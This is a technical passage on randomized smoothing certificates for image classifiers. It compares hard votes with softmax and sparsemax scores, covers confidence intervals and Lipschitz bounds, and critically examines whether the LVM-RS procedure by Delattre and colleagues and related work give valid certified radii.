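where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $h$. If $h$ is linear, both inequalities are equalities, since noise of size $\sigma$ along the slope changes the score by $L\sigma$. Halving the slope cuts the limit on the variance to a quarter. Hardmax has no finite slope, and it can turn tiny fluctuations into large ones. A score that moves between 0.49 and 0.51 has a standard deviation of at most 0.01, but rounding it to 0 or 1 can raise this to 0.5.

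The limit $\sigma^2L^2$ illustrates the idea, but for ordinary networks it is too loose to indicate the actual variance. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the limit is informative only if $\sigma L$ is below 0.5. In the 2025 follow-up, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre and colleagues searched for the steepest slope near test images. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.5, they found a constant of about 19, which makes $\sigma L$ about 9.5, well above 0.5. Without noise in training, the constant was 235, so training with noise makes the network much flatter. Multiplying the layers' constants instead gave about ten billion.

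The program therefore measures the variance from the sample. The empirical Bernstein inequality turns the measured variance $S$ into an allowance for error. With $n$ copies and a risk of $\alpha$, the true average differs from the sample average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\log(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Only the first term shrinks with the variance, because the second covers the chance that the measured variance is too low. Hoeffding's inequality, which Lecuyer and Levine also used, doesn't depend on the variance. The table compares the allowances at $\alpha = 0.001$ for the two earlier scores that average 0.8: a hard vote with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a soft score with one of 0.1.

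| Noisy copies | Hoeffding, either score | Bernstein, hard vote | Bernstein, soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.186 | 0.335 | 0.218 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.0186 | 0.0174 | 0.0057 |
| 100,000 | 0.0059 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 |

With 100 copies, Hoeffding's bound is tighter than Bernstein's even for the soft score. With 10,000 copies, the Bernstein allowance for the soft score is a third of the allowance for the vote. The certified radius is then 0.82σ for the soft score and 0.78σ for the vote, or 0.80σ if the vote uses the Clopper-Pearson interval. Without sampling error, the radius would be 0.84σ. Lower variance alone therefore adds only a few percent to the radius, unless copies are scarce.

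### What happens to the margin

The larger effect of an output map is on the average itself. Suppose there are two classes, and over the noisy copies cat's logit leads dog's by 0.2 on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2. These are the results for 10,000 copies, using the Bernstein allowance throughout:

| Map | Average score for cat | Standard deviation | Certified radius |
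|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax | 0.841 | 0.366 | 0.94σ |
| Sparsemax, $t = 0.1$ | 0.832 | 0.316 | 0.91σ |
| Sparsemax, $t = 1$ | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.24σ |
| Softmax, $t = 1$ | 0.549 | 0.049 | 0.11σ |

Softmax has by far the lowest variance but also the smallest radius, because its average score is barely above one half. Sparsemax at a low temperature removes a quarter of hardmax's variance and keeps nearly all of its margin, but hardmax still has the largest radius here.

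Averaging soft scores certifies a larger radius than counting votes when the network is right by a wide margin and wrong by a narrow one. Suppose cat's score is 0.95 on 60% of the copies and 0.45 on the rest. Cat gets 60% of the votes, which certifies a radius of 0.20σ after the allowance. Its average score is 0.75, which certifies 0.64σ. If cat scored 0.95 on only 45% of the copies and 0.45 on the rest, dog would get the most votes, but cat would still have the higher average score. Averaging and voting therefore give different classifiers, and either may be right where the other is wrong.

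Which map gives the largest radius therefore depends on how an image's logits behave under noise. Delattre and colleagues show this for one ImageNet image at $\sigma = 1$, where both softmax and sparsemax certified a larger radius than hardmax at some temperatures.

### The Lipschitz constant of a smoothed score

If a network's slope already has a limit, adding noise lowers it further. Delattre and colleagues calculate the combined effect exactly. Let the score $h$ of one class lie between 0 and $r$, the simplex mass, and let it have Lipschitz constant $L$. The slope of the averaged score in a direction $v$ of length 1 is

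$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot\delta)\,h(x+\delta)\big].$$

They pair every noise vector $\delta$ with its mirror image $\delta'$, which has the opposite component along $v$ and is otherwise the same. The two are equally likely, so the slope equals

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot\delta)\,\big(h(x+\delta) - h(x+\delta')\big)\big].$$

The points $x+\delta$ and $x+\delta'$ lie $2|v\cdot\delta|$ apart. Their scores can therefore differ by at most $2L|v\cdot\delta|$, and also by at most $r$. Writing $Z$ for the component $v\cdot\delta$, which is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope is at most

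$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|Z|\min(r,\ 2L|Z|)\big] \;=\; L\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{r}{2^{3/2}L\sigma}\right).$$

Here the error function, erf, gives the probability that $|Z|$ is less than $r/(2L)$. The worst score is a ramp that rises from 0 to $r$ at slope $L$, with $x$ at its midpoint. The ramp extends $r/(2L)$ to either side of $x$, so the bound is its slope times the probability that the noisy input stays on the ramp. Averaging the ramp over the noise gives exactly this slope at $x$, so no smaller bound holds for all such scores.

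With little noise, nearly every copy stays on the ramp and the bound is close to $L$. With a lot of noise, it approaches $r/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which doesn't depend on $L$. These are the values for $L = 1$ and $r = 1$:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Bound from the network alone | Bound from the noise alone | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
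| 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The combined bound improves most on the better of the other two when those two are equal, at $\sigma = r/(L\sqrt{2\pi})$. There it is about $0.79L$, which makes the certified radius a little over a quarter larger than either of the other bounds would give. Delattre and colleagues call this noise level optimal, but it doesn't necessarily give the largest radius. More noise would lower the bound further but would usually shrink the margin too.

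They present the limit $r/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ as a twofold improvement on a bound by Salman and colleagues, and credit it to the assumption that the network is Lipschitz. The limit doesn't need that assumption, because for $r = 1$ it equals $0.399/\sigma$, which already followed from the $1/\sigma$ result for any network. The assumption does improve the bound at moderate noise.

For the whole vector of scores, the same argument gives the bound $L\,\text{erf}(r/(2L\sigma))$. The only change is that two score vectors can lie up to $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart. The two simple bounds are then equal at $\sigma = r/(L\sqrt{\pi})$, where the combined bound is again $0.79L$.

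### A test on a 5-Lipschitz network

Delattre and colleagues tested the combined bound on a small CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 5. They set the simplex mass to 3 and used the noise level at which the two simple bounds agree, about 0.34. The table shows certified accuracy in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies per image for the two methods that use noise:

| Radius | Network alone | Noise alone | Combined bound |
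|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.19 | 33.6 | 32.0 | 46.2 |
| 0.25 | 27.18 | 28.17 | 39.09 |
| 0.42 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 21.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 13.5 |

All three columns use the basic certificate. The first divides the logit gap of a single run by $\sqrt{2}\times 5$. The second divides the margin of the averaged scores by the same number, because the bound from the noise alone is also 5 at this noise level. The third uses the combined bound, 3.95.

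The middle column therefore omits a step of standard randomized smoothing, which applies $\Phi^{-1}$ to the averages before computing the radius. Without this step, a mass of 3 and a constant of 5 limit the radius to $3/(5\sqrt{2}) = 0.424$, which explains the zero at radius 0.5. The gain from 28% to 39% is over the basic certificate and isn't evidence that the combined bound improves on the usual smoothing radius.

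The combined bound can't account for the whole gain either. If both methods average the same scores, it multiplies the old radii by 1.27, so an image it certifies at 0.25 would have had a radius of at least 0.197 under the older bound. But the older bound certified only 32.0% of images at 0.19, and it can't have certified more at 0.197. The 39.09% reported for the combined bound at 0.25 is seven points higher, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

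Delattre and colleagues also varied the simplex mass on this network and found that each value gives a different trade-off between small and large radii, with the usual mass of 1 as just one option. The formula explains why. The table assumes the same network and noise, and the same logit gap on every noisy copy:

| Mass | Combined bound | Radius if the gap is 1 | Radius if the gap is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
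| 1 | 1.62 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3.95 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 4.82 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

A small mass lowers the constant but cuts off large margins, so a larger mass suits images with wider gaps.

### Choosing a map for each image

The full procedure, which Delattre and colleagues call LVM-RS, goes back to the usual smoothing radius and doesn't need to know the network's Lipschitz constant. It keeps the mass at 1 and looks for the best output map separately for each image:

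1. Run the network on a first batch of noisy copies and store the logits.
2. Convert the stored logits to scores with hardmax, softmax and sparsemax, trying 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50.
3. For each combination, average the scores, subtract the Bernstein allowance from the top class and add it to the others, and compute the radius.
4. Keep the map and temperature with the largest radius.
5. Run the network on a second, larger batch of new copies. Apply the chosen map, correct the averages for sampling error in the same way, and return the top class with its radius.

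As with hard votes, using new copies prevents chance results in the first batch from biasing the reported radius. Every combination uses the same stored logits, so the search adds little computation. The average time per image rose from 7.10 to 7.11 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 6.46 to 7.03 seconds on ImageNet. The search may choose a different map for an attacked image, which raises a separate question about what the radius guarantees.

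### Certified accuracy

The main experiments use the denoising approach of Carlini and colleagues, with a vision transformer as the classifier. Delattre and colleagues didn't retrain either network. They compared hard votes and Clopper-Pearson intervals with their own procedure, at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. There were 100,000 copies per image for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, using whichever noise level did best at each radius:

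| Dataset | Radius | Hard votes | LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 86.72 | 88.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 74.41 | 76.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 58.25 | 60.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 40.96 | 43.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 29.91 | 32.35 |
| ImageNet | 0 | 79.88 | 80.66 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 69.57 | 69.84 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 51.55 | 53.85 |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 36.04 | 36.04 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 25.53 | 27.43 |
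| ImageNet | 3 | 14.01 | 14.31 |

The gain is about two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and between zero and 2.3 on ImageNet. This is modest, but the method adds almost no overhead and works on an existing network. On an ImageNet network that Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, the gain was smaller, from 62.4% to 63.4% at radius 0.5 and from 51.2% to 51.4% at radius 0.7.

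At a fixed noise level, the gains are much larger, and they grow with the noise:

| Dataset | Noise $\sigma$ | Radius | Hard votes | LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0 | 74.1 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.4 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.3 | 39.2 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.5 | 33.1 | 43.2 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.5 | 49.1 | 55.6 |
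| ImageNet | 1 | 3 | 14.0 | 14.3 |

On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$, the procedure adds 10 to 12 points. But hard votes with less noise already certify 58% at a radius of 0.5, so these large gains matter mostly to someone who has to use one noise level for all radii. Part of the gains also comes from the two methods using different confidence intervals.

The reported certified accuracy of 14.31% at radius 3 with $\sigma = 1$ doesn't fit the procedure as described. With 10,000 copies, the Bernstein allowance is at least 0.0018 even if every copy gives the same score, which limits the radius to 2.92σ. The program may use the Clopper-Pearson interval whenever it chooses hardmax, which would raise the limit to 3.20σ.

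### Later work on the same problem

The full radius formula needs simultaneous bounds, and the simplest way to get them is to divide the risk $\alpha$ equally among the classes. With 1,000 classes, this nearly doubles the second term of the Bernstein allowance and raises the first by 38%.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, by Delattre and colleagues, reduces this penalty for hard votes. The method uses a first batch of votes to merge the unpopular classes into one group, as long as the group has no more votes than the runner-up. An upper bound on the group's total vote share also holds for each class in it. On ImageNet this usually left three to five groups, so each could have a much larger part of the risk. The resulting certified accuracy kept much of the simpler radius's advantage at small perturbations and much of the full formula's advantage at large ones.

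The same paper uses a bound on the network's slope, its Lipschitz constant, to enlarge the usual smoothing radius. The standard formula covers the worst case, a network whose score jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, but the score of a network with limited slope can only rise gradually. With a Lipschitz constant of 4 and noise of 0.12, taken from a trained network, the radius for an average score just above one half grows by about 18%. The gain shrinks as the score approaches 1, where the two formulas agree.

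On CIFAR-10, these larger radii came closer to the accuracy the network kept under attack. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that the radii are estimates, not certificates. The search for the steepest slope may miss a steeper one, and they evaluated the smoothed network's slope only at the image itself, not in the region around it.

Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, keeps the soft scores but avoids bounding every class. For each noisy copy, the method subtracts the best rival's score from the top class's score, and it bounds the average of this lead. This takes only one interval, and the result is safe because the average lead over the best rival never exceeds the lead in average scores. The interval comes from a betting argument like Voráček's, but for scores instead of votes.

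Liang tested this on CIFAR-10 with softmax at temperature 1 and noise of 0.5. With 100 copies per image, the share of images with a correct label and a guaranteed margin of at least 0.5 rose from 15.7% to 17.3%. With 500 copies, it rose from 32.2% to 32.9%. The advantage shrinks with more copies and at higher temperatures.

Liang reports larger gains for the usual smoothing radius, but these are doubtful. The method applies $\Phi^{-1}$ to each copy's score and then averages, whereas the certificate requires $\Phi^{-1}$ of the average score. For scores above one half, the method's value is at least as large as the one the certificate requires. If half the copies score 0.99 and half 0.51, for example, the method gives 1.18, but applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the average score of 0.75 gives only 0.67. A lower bound on the method's value can therefore overstate the certified radius.

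## How much of the gain from soft scores is due to the output map

In 2024 experiments by Delattre and colleagues, soft scores raised certified accuracy by up to 12 points at a fixed noise level. But their procedure also made two other changes, either of which can alter the radius even if the output map stays the same. It replaced the Clopper-Pearson interval with the empirical Bernstein bound, and it bounded the runner-up's probability directly instead of assigning the runner-up all the probability left over from the top class, as is usual. Based on the published numbers, bounding the runner-up's probability directly appears to explain most of the largest gains, and the map appears to add at most one or two points.

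### Which radius the hard votes used

The full radius formula is $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2))$, and the simple one is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$. Delattre and colleagues say they used the full formula to compare their method with hard votes, but they don't explain how they bounded $p_2$ for the votes. If they used $1-p_1$ as the bound, the full formula reduces to the simple one.

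The paper's hard-vote results on ImageNet could not have come from bounding all 1,000 classes and dividing the risk of 0.001 equally among them. With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 copies, that method would give a unanimous vote a lower bound of 0.99862 for the top class and an upper bound of 0.00138 for each rival, so the largest radius it could certify is 2.99. But hard votes certified 14.01% of images at radius 3. The paper must therefore have used either the simple radius or a less cautious division of the risk.

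The baseline more likely used the simple radius, since the gains appear even at radius 0. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy there rose from 74.1% to 79.8%. With 100,000 votes, the full formula counts an image once the correct class leads by about one percentage point, while the simple radius rejects every image on which that class gets less than half the votes. Soft scores can also correct some labels, but a change of formula is a more plausible explanation for a gain of almost six points.

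### What the runner-up's probability adds

Voráček kept hard votes as the output map and found that the full formula raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 1$ from 0.50 to 0.61, a gain of 22%.

Delattre and colleagues compared the two formulas on a subset of ImageNet images, using the Bernstein bound:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Full formula | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.89 | 5.89 |
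| 0.30 | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| 0.35 | 3.68 | 3.21 |
| 0.40 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| 0.50 | 1.28 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

These numbers are labelled as radii, but with 10,000 copies at a noise of 0.25, this bound can't certify a radius above 0.73. The numbers make sense if both columns leave out the factor $\sigma/2$, which wouldn't affect the comparison within a row. The full and simple formulas agree at low noise, but at a noise of 0.5 the full formula gives more than twice the value of the simple one.

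The gains from soft scores follow the same pattern. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, where the choice of formula hardly matters, the gains were 0.8 points at radius 0 and 0.3 points at radius 0.5. At $\sigma = 1$, the gain at radius 0.5 was 6.5 points. The low-noise figures are the best available estimate of what the map adds after subtracting the loss from a looser interval. On CIFAR-10, the gain at the same low noise was 1.6 points at radius 0.2. This estimate is rough because the map might add more at high noise, where votes vary more.

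The choice of formula matters more for soft scores than for votes, so the effects of the map and the formula aren't additive. Suppose there are ten classes, and cat gets 90% of the votes and dog 10%. Both formulas give a certified radius of 1.28σ. Now suppose the softmax scores average 0.6 for cat and 0.044 for each of the nine other classes. The simple formula gives only 0.25σ, because it assigns the remaining 0.4 to a single rival class. The full formula gives 0.98σ. A comparison that uses the simple formula throughout is therefore biased against softmax.

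### The closest existing comparisons

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) compares hard votes with softmax scores at several temperatures by certifying the same nine CIFAR-10 networks with each. The networks were trained with three methods at three noise levels. Both kinds of certification used the simple radius, with Clopper-Pearson intervals for the votes and the Bernstein bound for the scores. Hard votes consistently gave larger radii.

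Lowering the temperature brought softmax close to hardmax, but a gap remained. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to the Bernstein bound, which is reasonable because the scores were almost votes at low temperature. Their result is compatible with the 2024 gains, because they didn't try the full formula or choose a separate map for each image.

They did find soft scores useful in training. They trained networks to enlarge the radius computed from softmax averages, then certified them with votes. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the average certified radius was 0.556, compared with 0.416 for the network of Cohen and colleagues. The temperature also mattered here. With the other settings fixed, the average radius was 0.513 at $t = 1$, 0.556 at $t = 1/16$ and 0.517 at $t = 1/64$. All three networks were certified the same way, so these differences come from the training loss, apart from chance variation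 between runs.

Delattre and colleagues directly compared maps and temperatures on only one ImageNet image. They applied the Bernstein bound to every map, including hardmax, for which they could have used the tighter Clopper-Pearson interval. Liang certified both hard votes and softmax scores but didn't compare them.

### When each interval wins

When all 100,000 copies give the top class a score of 1 and the risk is 0.001, the Bernstein bound certifies a radius of 3.57σ, while the Clopper-Pearson bound on hard votes certifies 3.81σ. No fixed rule for scores can do better than Clopper-Pearson in this case. Votes are themselves scores between 0 and 1, so a rule that is valid for all such scores must also be valid for votes, and on unanimous votes any lower bound above Clopper-Pearson's would be wrong too often for some true probabilities.

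The Bernstein bound does better when the votes are split but the soft scores are steady. The table compares certified radii for votes and soft scores with the same average, using the simple formula:

| Average | Standard deviation of soft scores | Votes, 1,000 copies | Soft scores, 1,000 copies | Votes, 100,000 copies | Soft scores, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.46σ | 2.10σ | 3.81σ | 3.57σ |
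| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.98σ | 1.90σ | 2.29σ | 2.32σ |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.70σ | 0.74σ | 0.83σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.13σ | 0.19σ | 0.24σ | 0.25σ |

With 100,000 copies, the soft scores gain only about 0.01σ to 0.03σ in the lower three rows. A slightly lower average would cancel this gain. In the row for 0.8, votes do better again if the soft map lowers the average by 0.003. Lower variance is therefore unlikely to explain gains of several points in the CIFAR-10 experiments, which also used 100,000 copies.

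Even Voráček's optimal confidence interval improves only slightly on Clopper-Pearson, so getting much more precision from hard votes requires more votes. On CIFAR-10, narrowing an interval to a width of 0.01 took about 200,000 votes per image with his methods and 769,000 with the earlier method of Horváth and colleagues.

### Bounding every class at once

The full formula needs an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, but nobody knows in advance which class is the runner-up. One solution is to bound the probability of every class. If each of ten intervals has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be almost 0.01. The Bonferroni correction gives each interval a risk of 0.0001, which keeps the total at or below 0.001 however the intervals depend on each other. With 1,000 classes, each interval gets a risk of one in a million and has to be wider.

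The class partitioning method that Delattre and colleagues published in 2025 reduces the number of intervals. Suppose the first 100 votes are 45 for cat, 20 for dog, 12 for fox, 10 for wolf and 13 spread over other classes. The method first groups all classes except cat and dog, for a total of 35 votes. This is more than dog has, so it removes the largest class in the group, fox, leaving 23. That is still more than dog's 20, so it also removes wolf, leaving 13. The risk is now divided among five intervals instead of 1,000, and a new batch of votes determines the bounds.

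The table compares ways of dividing the risk for two images, each with 10,000 votes. In the first, cat gets 4,500 votes, dog gets 3,000, and many other classes share the remaining 2,500. In the second, cat gets every vote.

| Method | Split votes | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple radius | none | 3.20σ |
| Full formula, 1,000 classes | 0.14σ | 2.99σ |
| Full formula, three groups | 0.16σ | 3.16σ |
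| Full formula, top class and one rival | 0.16σ | 3.17σ |

With no sampling error, the split votes would certify 0.20σ. Partitioning recovers some of the loss on both images. In tests, it kept much of the advantage of both the simple radius and the full formula. Delattre and colleagues found that it did better than both in some intermediate cases, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes. All of these results used hard votes, and partitioning needs no extra runs of the network.

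The last row of the table is disputed. Voráček allocates part of the risk to the top class and the rest to the rival with the most votes, and found that the exact split hardly mattered. Delattre and colleagues object that giving each of two intervals half the risk violates the Bonferroni correction, and give a counterexample where the resulting intervals are too narrow.

The objection to Voráček's division of the risk is correct if the intervals for all the classes must hold at once, but the radius doesn't require that. The rival with the most votes has at least as many as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high. That bound can fall below the true runner-up's probability only if the true runner-up's own bound does too, and the chance of that is at most half the total risk. Voráček's division is therefore valid as long as a separate batch of votes has already fixed the top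 class, as in the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. If the same votes also choose the top class, its lower bound has many chances to be wrong, and the objection is stronger.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) is more cautious, assigning half the risk to the top class and half to simultaneous bounds on all the other classes. It also notes that a released program for multiclass certification still uses the simple radius.

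The 2024 soft-score procedure by Delattre and colleagues requires the confidence intervals for all classes to hold simultaneously, but the published algorithm allows each class the full 0.001 risk of error. Dividing that risk among 1,000 classes would lower the largest radius the Bernstein bound can certify with 10,000 noisy copies from 2.92σ to 2.71σ.

### What smoothness might add

A soft score with a Lipschitz constant may have a larger certifiable radius than the usual formula gives, because it can't jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary as hard votes can. This would be a real advantage of a continuous map.

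The 2025 theorem of Delattre and colleagues calculates the improvement. Let the score of one class lie between 0 and 1, with Lipschitz constant $L$ and average $p$ under the noise. They look for the score whose average changes fastest as the input moves. Only the direction of movement matters, because averaging over the other directions preserves the range, the average and the limit on the slope. In that direction, the worst score is 0 up to a point $s_0$, rises at slope $L$, and stays at 1 from $s_0 + 1/L$ onwards. The position of this ramp follows from the average:

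$$p = 1 - L\int_{s_0}^{s_0+1/L}\Phi(s/\sigma)\,ds.$$

The slope of the averaged score is then at most

$$L\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_0+1/L}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_0}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

which is the slope of the ramp times the probability that a noisy copy lands on it. At $p = 1/2$ the ramp is centred on the input, and this equals the combined bound from the 2024 paper. As $L$ grows, the ramp becomes a jump and the usual bound returns.

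To get a radius, Delattre and colleagues convert this into a Lipschitz constant for $\Phi^{-1}$ of the average and take its largest value in a ball around the image. If $L$ holds everywhere, there is a simpler way. The limit on the slope depends only on the current average, so no average can fall faster than the ramp's does. The certified radius is therefore the distance the input can move before the ramp's average drops to 1/2. These are the results for $L = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.12$, the values they took from a trained network:

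| Average score | Usual radius | Radius with $L = 4$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.30σ | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 0.99σ | 18% |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.50σ | 17% |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.69σ | 16% |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 4.21σ | 13% |

An average soft score of 0.8 would certify the same radius as an 84% share of hard votes. Smoothness could offset a small loss of margin, but not the large loss that softmax often causes.

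The gain depends on $L\sigma$, which is too large for much gain in ordinary networks. Delattre and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants by searching for the steepest slope within 0.15 of test images, and compared them with the product of the layers' constants. The last column below gives the gain in radius, calculated from the local estimate, for an average just above 1/2, assuming the smoothing noise equals the training noise.

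| Network | Training noise | Local estimate | Product of layers | Gain in radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 | – |
| LiResNet | 0.12 | 11 | 13 | 2.4% |
| LiResNet | 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 | 1.1% |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 | 0.7% |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 23 billion | – |
| ResNet-110 | 0.12 | 27 | 1.0 trillion | 0.4% |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 3.2 trillion | 0.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion | 0.05% |
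| ResNet-110 | 1 | 3.8 | 132 billion | 0.3% |

The 18% gain comes from training LiResNet with noise of 0.5 and then smoothing it with noise of only 0.12. For a ResNet-110 smoothed with its training noise, the theorem adds almost nothing, even if the local estimates are correct.

The CIFAR-10 test mentioned earlier, in which the larger radii came closer to the accuracy under attack, used LiResNet, 1,000 images and a noise of 0.12. Both sets of radii were calculated using the Bernstein bound with the risk divided among all the classes, so only the radius formula differed. But the attack targeted the original network, and Delattre and colleagues say that attacking the smoothed network would probably give a lower accuracy.

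These larger radii are only estimates, but the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants could give a guarantee for LiResNet, though not for ResNet-110. For LiResNet at a training noise of 0.5, the product is 6, not far above the local estimate of 4.8. If 6 is an upper bound for the soft score, smoothing with a noise of 0.12 gives a radius about 8% larger than usual for averages just above 1/2. The program would have to compute the product in a way that never underestimates it. Delattre and colleagues use the power method, which can underestimate each layer's constant.

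### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons changes only the map. A test that isolated the map's effect would use the same network and noisy copies for every map, with the full radius formula and a valid division of the risk. It would fix each map and its temperature in advance, using separate images.

Such a test should include hard votes twice, once with the Clopper-Pearson interval to show the best that voting can do, and once with the same interval as the soft scores to show how much of any difference comes from the output map. The shared interval could be a betting bound like the one Liang used for scores, so that a loose Bernstein bound doesn't put the soft scores at a disadvantage. The 2024 procedure already stores the logits for every noisy copy, so the whole test could reuse them without running the network again.

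## Whether a certificate holds when the map is chosen for each input

The 2024 soft-score procedure by Delattre and colleagues chooses the map and temperature that produce the largest radius for each image. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier that uses this one map for every input. But the procedure may choose a different map for the changed image that an attacker submits.

All the maps give the same label on a single run of the network, so choosing the map for each input would be harmless there. Two maps can disagree when the scores are averaged over noisy copies of the input.

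### How two maps can disagree

Suppose there are two classes, A and B. On 60% of the noisy copies the network scores A at 0.55 and B at 0.45, and on the other 40% it scores A at 0.05 and B at 0.95.

| Map | A | B | Label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard votes | 0.60 | 0.40 | A | 0.25σ |
| Averaged scores | 0.35 | 0.65 | B | 0.39σ |

A procedure that picks the larger radius uses the averaged scores and returns B.

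Suppose the inputs on which the network leans towards A form a half-space, and an attacker moves the image 0.1σ towards that half-space. A's share of the votes rises to 63.8%, and B's average score falls to 0.631. The votes now certify a radius of 0.35σ and the averages 0.33σ, so the procedure switches to votes and returns A. A move of 0.1σ has changed the label, although the reported radius was 0.39σ. The moved image is also certified, but as A, and each image lies inside the other's certified ball.

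Adding more maps to choose from doesn't make the certificate hold. If the scores above are softmax outputs at temperature 1, sparsemax at a temperature of about 2.9 gives the original image an even larger radius for B, 0.47σ, but the label then changes at a distance of 0.14σ.

A high average score does rule out a disagreement with the votes. Let a class have average score $p$ and a share $h$ of the votes. Its score is at most 1 on the copies it wins and at most 1/2 on the others, where some other class scores at least as high. Therefore

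$$p \le h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h \ge 2p - 1.$$

An average above 3/4 means that the class also has a majority of the votes, but this guarantee covers only the image itself. An average of 0.99 certifies a radius of 2.33σ, but a shift of 1.65σ could lower the average to 3/4. Beyond that distance, this argument no longer guarantees that the class has a majority of the votes.

### What the certificate covers

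Delattre and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that "the choice of produced classifier $\tilde F$ depends on input $x$". Their guarantee applies to the chosen classifier. If it returns $\hat y$ at $x$ with certified radius $R$, it also returns $\hat y$ for every input within distance $R$ of $x$.

This statement is correct, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. If someone fixes the map chosen at $x$ and applies it to any $x'$ in the ball, the label will be $\hat y$. The statement does not cover rerunning the whole procedure on $x'$, including the choice of map.

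The second case is the one that matters under attack, because the defender receives only the changed image and can't know which map the procedure would have chosen for the original. Hard votes at a fixed noise level avoid this problem because the same smoothed classifier handles both images. The 2024 results, which put the soft-score procedure two to three points ahead of hard votes on CIFAR-10, therefore compare two different guarantees. The hard-vote figure is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack, again up to sampling error, but the soft-score figure isn't a lower bound on the whole procedure's accuracy under attack.

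The second batch of noisy copies solves a separate, statistical problem. With 101 candidates, each with a 0.001 risk of error, the chance that at least one estimate is too high could reach 10%, so the selected candidate has to be certified on new copies. The new copies don't fix the problem caused by the change of map, since the example above fails even with exact averages, which are what infinitely many copies would give.

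### The same problem with noise levels

Researchers met this difficulty earlier, when they tried choosing the noise level $\sigma$ separately for each image. An image far from the decision boundary can tolerate more noise, which allows a larger radius. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues adjusted $\sigma$ for each image by gradient ascent on its certified radius. On the CIFAR-10 networks trained by the method of Cohen and colleagues, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% without retraining. On ImageNet it rose from 49.0% to 53.6%.

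Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, gave a counterexample to the first version of this method. Their network has two inputs and returns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 elsewhere. At the point (50, 0), the certified radius for class 0 keeps growing as the noise increases. With $\sigma = 20$ the radius is already about 77, so the certified ball includes the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts from $\sigma = 0.25$ keeps the noise small, and class 1 gets over 99.9% of the votes. Choosing an output map for each input can't inflate the radius this much, because the noise level stays fixed, but the certificate still fails because the choice can differ at another point in the ball.

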